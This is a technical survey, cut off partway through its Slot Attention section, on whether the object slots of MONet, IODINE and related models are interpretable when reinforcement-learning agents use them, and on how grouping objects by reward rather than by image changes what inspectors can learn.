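# Whether the object slots of learning agents are interpretable, and what grouping objects by reward changes

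## Slots, agents and what it would mean to understand them

Object-centric learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model represents an image as a small set of vectors, ideally one for each object, instead of one vector for the whole image. Researchers usually call these vectors slots. They hope that slots will let a model learn from fewer examples and handle new combinations of familiar things. Many also call slots meaningful or interpretable, and some build agents (programs that learn to choose actions) on top of slots, partly so that a person can see what information the agent is using.

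An invented example shows what that could mean. An agent moves around a yard and receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of it from above. The yard contains a red apple, a green pear, a grey rock and, along one side, a wall with a busy checked pattern. Eating the apple earns a point, eating the pear loses one, and the rock blocks the way. The wall's pattern changes from game to game but has no effect on anything.

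### One vector or several

An ordinary network compresses the yard into one list of numbers. Even if the list is tidy, with one number each for redness, greenness, apple shape and pear shape, all four numbers are as high for a red apple and a green pear as for a green apple and a red pear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses nearly the same pair of fruit to illustrate this "superposition catastrophe", in which the list records which features are present but not which belong together. A network can avoid the problem by giving each combination its own number, such as one for "red apple" and another for "red pear", but then the list doesn't record that both are red, which makes them hard to compare.

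A slot model might hold six vectors of sixteen numbers each. One describes the apple's colour, shape and position, four others describe the pear, the rock, the wall and the floor, and the sixth is spare. The same network weights produce every slot, so the slots share a format. If the third number stands for colour in one slot, it stands for colour in all of them. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) uses a similar model in a robot-arm controller trained by imitation. The model cuts each camera view into 196 patches and shares them among seven slots. In one episode, a single slot covered 122 patches, which showed the table background, while much smaller slots covered the cube and the goal marker.

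### How a model finds objects without labels

No one labels the apple in the model's training images. Most slot methods rely on an autoencoder, according to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An autoencoder is two networks in sequence. The encoder compresses the image into a latent vector ("latent" because no one observes or labels its numbers), and the decoder redraws the image from that vector alone. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction loss, typically the squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. Because the latent vector is far smaller than the image, the encoder has to find an efficient description.

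A variational autoencoder makes information cost something. For each latent number the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The loss then has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ the latent vector, $q$ the distribution that the encoder outputs and $p$ a fixed bell curve. The KL term measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. A latent number that carries no information about the image adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty sometimes leads each remaining number to encode one recognisable property, such as colour or horizontal position, and researchers call such a vector disentangled.

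To get slots, the decoder draws each slot separately and adds the drawings together under masks. A mask gives every pixel $i$ a weight between 0 and 1 for slot $k$:

$$\hat{x}_i=\sum_k m_{ik}\,\hat{x}_{ik},\qquad \sum_k m_{ik}=1$$

Because the weights at a pixel must sum to one, the slots compete for it. (In some designs the mask comes from the encoder's attention instead, but a person looks at it in the same way.)

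This competition produces objects rather than arbitrary patches because the parts of an object predict one another well and predict their surroundings badly, so a scene can be described compactly by giving each object its own short description. Greff and colleagues illustrate this with three balloons in front of a forest. If something hides half a balloon, you can guess the rest from the visible half, but if something hides a whole balloon, you can't tell from the surrounding forest that it was there. This grouping is unsupervised because it comes from regularities in the images, without labels or rewards.

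### What the agent adds

The points enter through reinforcement learning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard loop: the agent observes its environment, a rule called the policy picks an action, and the environment answers with a new observation. A reward function scores each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible in expectation. The value of a state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the reward still to come, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

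$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\big]$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the game ends when the agent reaches either fruit, a policy that reaches the apple on its third move has a value of 0.81, and one that reaches a pear on its third move has a value of −0.81.

Many agents learn a policy and an estimate of value at the same time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) outlines an arrangement in which an actor network chooses actions, a critic network estimates the long-term return they lead to, and training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Both networks can take slots as input, and they may rely on different ones.

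### Three questions in one word

"Interpretable" can mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency, meaning some grasp of how a model works, from explanations that people extract afterwards. It divides transparency by whether a person understands the whole model, its components or its training algorithm. Calling slots interpretable is a claim about components, but it leaves three questions open: which pixels a slot covers, what its numbers represent, and whether the agent's decision depends on it. We may be able to answer any one of these without being able to answer the other two.

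Even if one slot's mask outlines the pear to the pixel, simple tests may fail to recover the pear's colour or kind from the slot's sixteen numbers. The decoder is a large network, so it can reconstruct the pear from a complicated encoding. The policy may also ignore the slot. If the apple was always in the top left corner during training, the agent could reach it by always walking there.

A model could cut the yard into rectangular blocks, so that no mask follows any object. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, name this as one conceivable outcome when a model has more slots than it needs. The numbers in one block's slot may clearly encode something green and pear-shaped, but the agent that has memorised its corner still ignores them.

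The last combination is the most worrying for anyone who wants to decide whether to trust an agent by inspecting it. The mask covers scattered pixels from the rock, the wall and the edge of the pear, and nobody can interpret the numbers in the slot. Yet blanking the slot makes the agent walk into the pear.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. For the pixels, a person can look at the mask or compare it with a reference outline. Good outlines no longer require slots. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found that general segmentation models separate objects better than recent slot models do. They also point out that several benefits researchers commonly claim for object-centric learning, including "better understanding of representations", have little empirical support.

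The standard tool for interpreting the numbers in a slot is a probe, a simple predictor that researchers train afterwards to read a property such as "pear" from them. A successful probe shows that the slot contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point at length about neural networks in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a property from trained language networks well above chance even when the property was random noise that didn't help with the task.

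To find out whether the decision depends on the slot, somebody has to interfere with the slot and watch the agent. Barez and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. In the first, the researcher takes the direction $w$ along which the probe reads "pear" and deletes it from the vector $h$:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If the agent now eats pears, its avoidance depended on that information. If it still avoids them, the result is less clear, because another slot may hold a copy. The second test is to put the "pear" component of one slot into the slot for an apple and see whether the agent avoids the apple.

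Whether an agent depends on a slot also varies with what one wants explained. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts explanations by whether they concern a single action, a sequence of events or the policy as a whole. The rock's slot might determine one step around the rock and have almost no effect on the rest of the game.

### Grouping from the image up, or from the reward down

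So far the objects have come from the image alone, but the reward can also shape them. *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls these two approaches bottom-up and top-down. Bottom-up methods run unsupervised object discovery and pass the result to the agent. Top-down methods use only the reward signal to tie the agent's internal vectors to objects.

The case for bottom-up grouping rests on its generality. The grouping does not depend on the current reward, so if pears later start to earn points, the agent already has a slot for the pear. Bottom-up grouping also gives slots to objects the agent ignores. A person can blank the wall's slot and confirm that the agent plays as before. If the wall had no slot, a person could not tell from its absence whether the agent had good reason to leave the wall out or had never detected it.

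However, a reconstruction loss rewards a model far more for drawing a wall well than for drawing an apple. An apple drawn as a square four pixels across fills 16 of the yard's 4,096 pixels, or 0.4 per cent, while a wall ten pixels thick fills about 16 per cent and has a pattern that is hard to draw. A model short of capacity may therefore leave out the apple, which is the only thing that earns points.

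Top-down grouping weights objects by how much they affect the reward rather than by how many pixels they cover. It keeps only what helped the agent, so a person has less to inspect. However, learning this way requires rewarded events. It may also merge objects that have the same consequences, which the formal theory of equivalent states makes precise. And if a shadow always falls beside an apple, it predicts the reward as well as the apple does, so the reward gives no basis for distinguishing the two.

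Yi and colleagues compared an agent of each kind in a small game called Hunter. The player earns one point for catching a cow or shooting a zombie and five for clearing the board, but loses a point and the game if a zombie catches it. The top-down agent did fairly well on a crowded board with four cows and four zombies but badly on emptier boards. The researchers think the emptier boards gave it too few rewarded encounters to learn objects from. The bottom-up agent did better than the top-down agent on the emptier boards but made no progress on the crowded one. Yi and colleagues blame the simple network that reasoned over its objects, so this failure is not much evidence against bottom-up grouping itself.

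Their second game, Crafter, is a better test of the grouping. It has 18 kinds of resource, terrain and object, and rewards are sparse. The discovery model missed some objects because it was trained on images from a random player, which almost never came across them. So bottom-up grouping is general only across the images it was trained on. Both agents did poorly, scoring 3.94 (bottom-up) and 4.22 (top-down).

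A hybrid by the same authors scored 12.31. It trains its image encoder on reward and, with a weight of 0.01, on predicting the object categories that the discovery model has found. The encoder can still learn from reward about objects that the discovery model misses. The hybrid also has a separate small network for each category, so the study could directly test how much the agent depends on each one. Switching off the zombie network cut the average return on a board of four zombies from 8.27 to 1.17, but on a board of four cows the return fell only from 8.29 to 8.13. Switching off the cow network cut the return on the cow board to 4.90 and did not affect the return on the zombie board. These results are good evidence about what the agent uses to make decisions. They don't show whether the outlines were right, and nobody in the study tried to interpret the vectors.

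### Why "object" has no single right answer

There is no single correct list of the objects in a scene. If there were, the bottom-up approach would have a fixed target and reward could only distort it. Zimmermann and colleagues say that whether a tree is one object, or each branch and leaf is a separate one, depends to a degree on the task. Greff and colleagues give the example of stacked chairs. Someone carrying them to another room does best to treat the stack as one object, someone counting them needs the single chairs, and someone repairing a chair needs its parts. Those divisions nest inside one another, but the lines and sentences on a page of text do not, since a sentence can start partway through one line and end partway through another.

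A slot model still has to divide a scene in some way, and the number of slots partly determines how. Zimmermann and colleagues found that models trained with far too many slots split objects up, while models trained with far too few merged some objects and split others. *HSA* (2026) avoids choosing a single division by keeping several for the same photograph. In a street scene, one level has a slot for all the cyclists and a slot for all the bicycles, while a second level has a slot for each rider with their bicycle. But an agent, or a person watching it, still has to know which level matters at a given moment.

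The task is an obvious candidate for settling that, and Greff and colleagues suggest that success at the task could steer the division. Maggio and Carlone (2025), in *Bayesian Fields*, build a mapping system on a similar idea. It breaks a scene into small fragments, then merges neighbours step by step, starting with the cheapest merger. The cost of merging fragments $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}=\big(p_i+p_j\big)\cdot D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big[p(y|i),\,p(y|j)\big]$$

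where $p_i$ and $p_j$ reflect how much each cluster already contains, $p(y|i)$ is the relevance of fragment $i$ to each task $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much two such relevance profiles differ. Fragments that matter equally to every task merge for free. Given the task "move hats and gloves", the system treats a pile of winter clothing as one object. Given "get buckle", it picks out the buckle. By the same rule two squares of the yard's patterned wall would merge at no cost, and the apple and the pear would stay apart.

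In that system, the person who will use the map also writes the tasks. But an agent's reward comes from whoever set up its training, and the person inspecting the agent may want to know something else. Dividing the yard into apple, pear and everything else might be good enough for collecting points, but someone trying to find out why the agent keeps getting stuck behind the rock would need the rock to be separate too.

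## MONet and the claim that its slots are meaningful

MONet, short for Multi-Object Network, is a slot model that learns without labels to divide pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes into parts. Burgess, Matthey and colleagues introduced it in *MONet* (2019), where they call these parts "semantically meaningful" and report that single numbers in a slot control features that a person can name. Two later studies put MONet inside agents, so we can examine the claim for the masks that divide the picture, the numbers in the slots, and the agents' behavior.

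### How MONet divides an image

MONet trains an attention network and a variational autoencoder together. The attention network produces the masks one at a time, and the autoencoder encodes and reconstructs the region under each mask. The slots share a format because every region passes through the same autoencoder.

As it works through the slots, the attention network keeps a record, called the scope, of how much of each pixel is still unexplained. The scope $s_0$ starts at 1 everywhere. At step $k$ the network looks at the image and the current scope and outputs a share $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask is that share of whatever remains:

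$$m_k = s_{k-1}\,\alpha_k,\qquad s_k = s_{k-1}\,(1-\alpha_k)$$

The last slot's mask is the remaining scope, so $m_K = s_{K-1}$. For example, with three slots, a pixel's attention might be 0.2 at the first step, so its first mask value is 0.2 and its scope falls to 0.8. If the attention at the second step is 0.9, the second mask value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That leaves 0.08 for the third slot, and the three mask values sum to 1.

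The encoder then receives the image together with one mask and produces that slot's latent vector $z_k$, which has sixteen numbers. From these the decoder draws a complete image and also its own guess at the mask. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_{k} m_k\,p_\theta(x|z_k)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\prod_k q_\phi(z_k|x,m_k)\,\Big\|\,p(z)\Big)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(c|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(c|\{z_k\})\big)$$

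The first term is the reconstruction error. The probability $p_\theta(x|z_k)$ is high where slot $k$'s drawing matches the image. If only the second slot draws our pixel in the right colour, and a match counts as 1 and a miss as 0, the pixel's error is $-\log 0.72$, or 0.33. The error would be 0 if the second slot had the whole pixel, so training moves each pixel towards the slot that draws it best. What a slot draws outside its mask doesn't affect the error, so in the yard from the previous section, the floor's slot could draw unbroken floor under the rock.

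The second term is the usual penalty on information, summed over the slots and weighted by $\beta = 0.5$. The third compares the attention network's masks, $q_\psi$, with the decoder's, $p_\theta$, where $c$ is the slot a pixel belongs to. Its weight $\gamma$ is also 0.5.

Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) point out in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* that MONet builds the final image with the attention network's masks, not the decoder's. The slot's numbers contain the object's shape only to the extent that the third term makes them. So a person inspecting a slot can see a crisp outline of the pear while the sixteen numbers, which are all an agent receives, contain much less information about its shape.

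### From cheaper to meaningful

Nothing in the loss mentions objects. The reason to expect objects comes from an experiment in which Burgess and colleagues switched off the attention network and supplied the masks themselves. They built a dataset called Objects Room, with 64 by 64 pixel views of a room that holds three objects of random colour, size and shape, one to three of them in view. For each image they had seven correct masks: the floor, the sky, two stretches of wall and the three objects. They then trained the autoencoder under three conditions:

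| Masks supplied | Reconstruction error | What the redrawn images looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image in the first mask, the other six empty | Middle | Objects blurred, some missing |
| Correct mask for each element | Lowest, by a wide margin | Clearly better |
| Correct masks from a different, random scene | Highest | False edges where the masks cut across things |

The third condition is a good control because its masks have the same sizes and shapes as the correct ones. The gain therefore can't come merely from cutting the image into seven pieces. The KL penalty was about the same for the whole image and the correct masks, but higher for the wrong masks.

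Burgess and colleagues infer from this that the loss can be used to discover such divisions. Correct masks lower the loss, and training adjusts the masks to lower the loss, so training should find masks that follow the elements of the scene. The last step is weak because the experiment compared only three divisions out of an enormous number, and some fourth division could have a lower loss than the correct one without following any object.

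The full model, which had to find its own masks, did well on Objects Room. With seven slots, it gave separate masks to the floor and to each object, including some of the objects' shadows. But it put the wall and the sky in one slot, whereas the supplied masks had divided that region into three. I think it is reasonable to treat a backdrop as one item, but this division differs from the one that the motivating experiment treated as correct.

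Burgess and colleagues also ran the trained model for nine steps instead of seven. It handled empty rooms, rooms with six objects, and four overlapping objects of the same colour. The paper shows all this only in pictures and reports no segmentation score. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2021) later trained MONet with a somewhat different objective for *GENESIS-V2*. It scored a foreground ARI of 0.54 on Objects Room, compared with 0.85 for their own model.

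### Where the inference breaks

Dividing a scene makes reconstruction easier only if the network can't easily draw the whole scene at once. MONet's decoder is deliberately simple: it copies the slot's numbers to every pixel position, adds the coordinates, and applies a few small layers. In *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) tested how much the division depends on this simplicity by training 90 models, using a close relative of MONet from *GENESIS* (2019). With the simple decoder, the model divided scenes whether the slots had 1 number or 256. With a more capable decoder, it did so only when slots were very small. Given larger slots, it put the entire image in one of them and could still reconstruct it well. The objects a model finds therefore depend on a limit that its designers chose, and the easiest way to divide the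 same scene can change with the decoder.

Among models that do divide the scene, those that reconstruct simple images better also find objects better. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) trained MONet and three other slot models on five synthetic datasets, with ten random starts each. Lower reconstruction error correlated strongly with better agreement between the masks and the true objects. However, most objects in such datasets have a single colour, so grouping by colour and grouping by object give nearly the same answer.

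Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) compared how well models reconstruct images with how well they separate objects. They used *ClevrTex*, a dataset in which 60 materials such as brickwork, fabric and forest floor cover the objects and the background. They scored separation by dividing the area shared by a model's regions and the true ones by the total area the two cover. Of the ten models they tested, MONet had the lowest reconstruction error (146) but an overlap score of only 19.8 per cent. The model with the highest overlap score, 42.3 per cent, had an error of 383. That model finds compact patches and has little capacity for drawing backgrounds, and Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing detail may have helped it.

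The overlap score also penalises MONet because it counts the background, and models of this type tend to attach bits of background to nearby objects. Even on plain objects, MONet scored only 30.7 per cent. But Karazija and colleagues also saw in the images that MONet and similar models mostly followed regions of consistent colour, which the score doesn't explain.

Papa and colleagues found out how this happens by painting complex textures onto the objects in two standard datasets and comparing MONet with Slot Attention, whose decoder produces an object's shape and appearance together. MONet reconstructed the images considerably better but separated the objects significantly worse. Its attention network picked out pixels of one colour from all over the scene, so its autoencoder only had to paint a flat colour. If the yard's wall had red and white checks, such a slot could hold the red checks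 and the apple. Papa and colleagues tried to fix this by making MONet reconstruct less detail, but it still grouped pixels by colour even when its reconstructions were blurred.

This also made the slots less informative. Probes recovered objects' properties less well from MONet's slots than from Slot Attention's. Across all the trained models, the probes' success correlated strongly with how well the masks separated objects and only weakly with reconstruction error. So for textured scenes, I think we can't infer that a slot is meaningful because its contents are easier to draw. The inference holds for plain scenes because the easiest thing to draw there is usually an object.

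### What the numbers in a slot control

Burgess and colleagues used traversals to find out what the latent numbers mean. They took one slot, varied one number from −1 to +1 while holding the others fixed, and looked at how the slot's drawing changed. Some numbers changed an object's shape, others its colour, and others the camera's viewpoint. But the researchers picked the displayed numbers "based on visual inspection" and wrote the labels themselves, so we can't tell from the pictures how many of the sixteen numbers had no clear meaning.

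In MONet's slots, one number controlled the colour of objects and a different one controlled the colour of the backdrop. Changing another, labelled "size/class", could turn one kind of element into another. A person therefore needs to know what kind of thing a slot holds before reading its numbers, which complicates the idea of a shared format. Burgess and colleagues say that the readability of the numbers needs fuller assessment.

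Dang-Nhu (2021) replaced the visual check with a measurement in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*. The method trains a probe on all the slots together, then records which slots and numbers the probe relied on for each object's properties. The score is 100 per cent if every object depends on exactly one slot and every slot on one object. The models tested, including MONet, scored up to 90 per cent on flat coloured shapes and about 50 per cent on rendered 3D objects. Spreading every object evenly over two slots would score roughly 60 per cent, but Dang-Nhu considers 50 per cent decent because the scale is logarithmic.

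When Dang-Nhu also removed the KL penalties, the masks tended to get better, but the separation of information among the slots got worse. So a developer who tunes a model until its masks look right may be making the numbers in its slots harder to interpret.

### MONet inside agents

Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) built an agent called COBRA around MONet. It acts in Spriteworld, a flat arena of coloured shapes, by making one click to choose a spot and another to choose a direction. If the first click lands on a shape, the shape moves.

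COBRA first explores without any reward. MONet, which has eight slots of eight numbers each, trains on two million random images and then stays fixed. A second network learns to predict how an action changes each slot. A third learns to choose clicks whose effects are hard to predict, which in practice means clicking on shapes. When a task begins, the agent trains only one new network, which predicts reward from the slots. To act, the agent samples 128 possible actions, predicts the slots that would follow each one, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

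COBRA solved most tasks, such as sorting shapes by colour, after 100 to 1,000 rewarded steps. Agents using MPO, a standard algorithm, needed between a million and a hundred million. Watters and colleagues advise taking the exact figures with "a grain of salt", but the gap is several orders of magnitude. COBRA's exploration could also take up to ten million unrewarded steps, though only once for all tasks.

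Much of COBRA's speed must come from predicting and comparing actions rather than from its slots. One of the MPO agents had the same MONet slots and exploration policy as COBRA, and it still needed at least a million steps. When the researchers gave MPO the slots and the exploration policy separately, the exploration policy improved final performance more.

A person can inspect what COBRA expects each action to do, because MONet's decoder can turn predicted slots into pictures. The pictures don't show which slot made the predicted reward high, and Watters and colleagues did not blank slots to find out. They labelled the numbers in the slots by eye, as in the original paper. Slots are also hard to track because small visual changes can alter their order. Slot three may hold a red square in one frame and a blue circle in the next.

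Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Matters*, came closer to testing whether people can interpret the slots. They simulated a robot arm that had to lift, stack and push coloured cubes, and compared several ways of compressing its camera image. MONet represented the image as six slots of sixteen numbers each. The other methods included a model that tracks key points, an ordinary variational autoencoder, a hand-built colour detector and a random projection. The researchers first trained all the learned models on about 30 million steps from an agent that had been trained on the stacking task.

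The arm often learned nearly as well from MONet's slots as from the simulator's exact state, while an agent working from raw pixels did badly. But the arm also often learned nearly as well from the ordinary autoencoder's output, whose numbers have no separate meanings. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent's input is interpretable.

In the more informative condition, each agent received only two numbers. For MONet, people chose the two that seemed most relevant to the task, and the arm learned to lift the green cube. The autoencoder had to compress the whole image into two numbers, and its agent failed. MONet's success is better evidence than a labelled picture, because the agent could have failed if people had misread the slots. It also suggests that the green cube stayed in the same slot, since otherwise two fixed numbers would not have been enough. But the hand-built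 colour detector passed the same test, so the result shows little more than that MONet's slots can capture the position of a brightly coloured cube. Stacking and pushing require the positions of two cubes, or at least four numbers, and no agent with two numbers from MONet could do either task.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also used the numbers to create practice tasks. For each number, one task rewarded the arm for making it as large as possible, and another for making it as small as possible. Practising on MONet's numbers helped the arm learn the real task, while the ordinary autoencoder's numbers helped much less. Raising a number that tracks a cube's position means moving the cube, but there may be no simple way to raise a number that mixes several things.

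### What has replaced MONet

Few researchers would now start from MONet. Its fixed sequence of slots is slow for crowded scenes, and Engelcke and colleagues argued in *GENESIS-V2* that the sequence imposes an unnatural order on objects. On photographs of items for a robot to pick up, they measured an ARI of 0.11 for MONet and 0.55 for their own model, calculated over all pixels and from one training run each.

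*ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) describes Slot Attention, which updates all the slots in parallel over several rounds, as the mainstream approach. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists the main models built on it, including SAVi for video and DINOSAUR for real images. DINOSAUR reconstructs the features that a large pretrained vision network computes from the image, rather than the pixels. *FORLA* (2025) reports that recent slot models for complex real images all rely on such networks. Their slots no longer have to account for every check on a wall, which removes much of the reason to group by colour. But a decoder that outputs features produces no picture to inspect, so MONet's traversals, the main evidence for what its numbers meant, can't be applied directly to these models.

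## IODINE, Slot Attention and the claim of interpretable objects

MONet sets each mask once, whereas IODINE, a slot model from the same year that shares several of MONet's authors, revises all its slots together several times for each image. *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) introduced IODINE and claimed that a model can learn without labels to divide images into "interpretable objects with disentangled representations". The paper supports part of that claim with better evidence than MONet had, and it also reports several cases in which the model fails to divide the image properly into objects.

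### How IODINE revises its slots

IODINE stands for Iterative Object Decomposition Inference Network. Its decoder turns each slot $z_k$ into a drawing and a mask, then rescales the masks so that they sum to 1 at every pixel. Together they define how probable the model considers an image $x$:

$$p(x|z)=\prod_i\sum_k m_{ik}\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_{ik},\sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu_{ik}$ is the colour that slot $k$ draws at pixel $i$, $m_{ik}$ is the weight of the slot's mask there, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$ of 0.1. As in MONet's loss, a pixel is probable if some slot with a high weight there draws it in nearly the right colour. Every slot passes through the same decoder, so swapping two slots leaves the image unchanged.

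IODINE, unlike MONet, computes its masks from the numbers in its slots, so any outline a person sees is also available, in some form, to an agent that receives the slots. IODINE also tends to give a half-hidden object its full outline, and the rescaling then determines which object appears in front.

The hard part is finding the right slots for a given image. Which slot should take the apple depends on what the other slots have taken, and a single pass through an encoder handles that badly. IODINE therefore runs a loop. It keeps a mean and a spread for every number in every slot, and all slots start from the same learned values. In each round it draws random numbers from those ranges, decodes them and compares the result with the image. A refinement network $f_\phi$ then corrects each slot's means and spreads, written $\lambda_k$:

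$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}+f_\phi\big(z_k^{(t)},x,a_k\big)$$

The term $a_k$ holds the results of the comparison. It includes the slot's current drawing and mask, the probability of each pixel with and without slot $k$, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which changing the slot would improve the fit. The model runs five rounds on its main dataset.

The gradient is also how one slot's success relieves the others. Differentiating the reconstruction error gives the pull on slot $k$'s drawing at pixel $i$:

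$$r_{ik}\,\frac{x_i-\mu_{ik}}{\sigma^2},\qquad r_{ik}=\frac{m_{ik}\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_{ik},\sigma^2)}{\sum_j m_{ij}\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_{ij},\sigma^2)}$$

The factor $r_{ik}$ is slot $k$'s share of responsibility for the pixel. Suppose a pixel on the apple has a brightness of 0.8, and two slots with equal weights both draw it at 0.5. Each has a share of 0.5, so there is a strong pull on both to brighten it. Once the first slot draws it at 0.8, the second slot's share drops to about 0.01 and the pull on it becomes roughly 45 times weaker. The second slot can then describe the pear. Statisticians call this explaining away. In one of the paper's examples, two slots start on the same large cylinder and end on different objects.

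### The evidence for interpretable objects

Greff and colleagues tested IODINE mainly on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with three to six cubes, cylinders and spheres. It scored a foreground ARI of 0.988, against 0.962 for MONet. On Multi-dSprites, which shows two to five flat coloured shapes, MONet did much better, scoring 0.904 to IODINE's 0.767. Greff and colleagues attributed most of IODINE's shortfall to blurred boundaries, which they could not explain. The scores are averages over five random starts. The researchers also used foreground ARI to choose each model's settings, and calculating it requires labelled outlines, so the labels helped select the reported versions even though neither model trained on them.

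The paper calls IODINE's segmentation "readily interpretable", meaning that the masks match the objects the dataset's designers placed in the scene. That is a fair use of the word for CLEVR, where hardly anyone would dispute what the objects are.

The evidence about what the slots' values encode is stronger for IODINE than for MONet. Greff and colleagues matched each object to a slot by comparing masks, then trained a single-layer probe to read the object's properties from the slot. It recovered colour, shape, size and position with high accuracy. A single layer can do little decoding, so the slots must have held these properties in a fairly direct form. The probe did far worse on the single vector of an ordinary variational autoencoder.

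They also ran traversals, as for MONet, but chose the numbers for the main example by how much information each carried rather than by eye. An appendix adds examples and slots chosen at random. In the main example, each number changes one property of an orange cylinder. The random examples are less tidy. Moving a brown cylinder made it overlap its neighbours wrongly, because a different number controlled which object was in front. When the researchers moved a blue sphere away, a bright spot appeared behind it in the background's slot. The background slot therefore held a trace of where the sphere had been, which would remain if someone blanked the sphere's slot to test whether an agent relied on it.

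All of these results depend on the choice of decoder, which is the same simple type as MONet's. Replacing it with one that builds the image up from a small grid lowered the ARI on CLEVR6 from 0.99 to 0.67. Many slots then held several objects, and some objects appeared in several slots. The probe predicted shape and size no better from these slots than from the ordinary autoencoder. Greff and colleagues warn that they did little to tune the replacement, so the drop may overstate the difference.

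### Where the objects fall apart

When IODINE was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, it divided pictures mostly into regions of similar colour. Greff and colleagues were not surprised, because ImageNet probably lacks the variation in pose, lighting and distance that a model would need to learn objects from scratch. On Textured MNIST, which combines handwritten digits with textures, IODINE modelled the background but mostly missed the digits. It still found the objects in a greyscale version of CLEVR, so it can group without colour. But when colour and object boundaries don't match, IODINE often groups by colour, as MONet did.

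The number of slots during training also matters. Models trained on CLEVR6 with only three or five slots had to put several objects in each slot, and they learned tangled descriptions much like those of the ordinary autoencoder. Giving them more slots after training did not untangle the descriptions.

A model trained with enough slots fails differently when a scene has too many objects for it. It often leaves out some objects and represents the rest well. This is harder for an inspector to notice, because every slot looks clean. If the yard contained ten pears, the person would have to compare the redrawn image with the original to see that some were missing.

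### One image, several groupings

The most awkward result for anyone who wants to interpret an agent's object slots comes from small images of three Tetris pieces. Greff and colleagues gave a trained model an arrangement of blocks that could be divided into three pieces in three different ways. When they ran the model repeatedly on this image, without retraining it, the results varied. Sometimes it put the same pieces in different slots, and sometimes it divided the blocks into different pieces. Occasionally the division was invalid and the model reconstructed the image incorrectly.

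The variation comes from the random numbers IODINE draws in each round. A small difference early on can move the slots towards one reading, and explaining away then keeps them there. Greff and colleagues count this as a strength. Human perception also switches between readings of an ambiguous picture, and an ordinary encoder that always gave one answer would not show that others fit equally well.

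The inspector's conclusion should depend on what changed. If only the order of the slots changed, the model has found the same objects, but an earlier note that "slot three is the apple" can no longer be relied on. An invalid division of the scene should produce a high reconstruction error. If both groupings are valid, neither alone shows how the model groups the scene, so the inspector needs to run the encoder many times and count how often each grouping appears. These counts need cautious interpretation because Greff and colleagues do not report whether the frequencies match the probability of each grouping.

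If someone reruns the encoder to explain an agent's action, the second run may produce a different grouping from the one the agent acted on. An accurate explanation has to use the slots from the moment of the decision, so the system must record them or the random numbers used to produce them. An inspector can then give the policy the other groupings and compare its actions. If the agent takes the same action under all of them, the ambiguity hardly matters for that decision. Otherwise, the random choice of grouping is part of the reason for the action.

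### The proposal to let the task decide

Greff and colleagues end by proposing that signals from the task influence both what the model decomposes and how. They point out that a complex scene can contain far more objects than a model could represent, such as the grains of sand on a beach, and that a task gives feedback about which objects matter. In an appendix, they add that IODINE might suit this approach because its loop already revises the slots in response to feedback, but that it is less clear how to do the same in MONet.

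The proposal is to let the task determine both *what* to decompose and *how*. The first choice would leave some things out, such as the pattern on the yard's wall. The second would move the boundaries between objects, and could settle cases like the Tetris image, where the picture alone doesn't favor one reading. If an agent had to pick up one piece, a wrong grouping would make it expect some blocks to move that would stay where they are. Later work with reward develops both parts. But Greff and colleagues ran no experiment on the idea, and they argue that it would help models cope with larger scenes, not that people would find the resulting objects easier to understand.

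### Slot Attention

IODINE is slow because every round of its loop decodes the whole image and works out gradients. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, removed the decoder from the loop. An encoder first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The slots start as random draws from one learned bell curve. In each round, the model computes a score $M_{ij}$ for how well grid position $i$ matches slot $j$, then converts the scores into shares:

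$$\text{attn}_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

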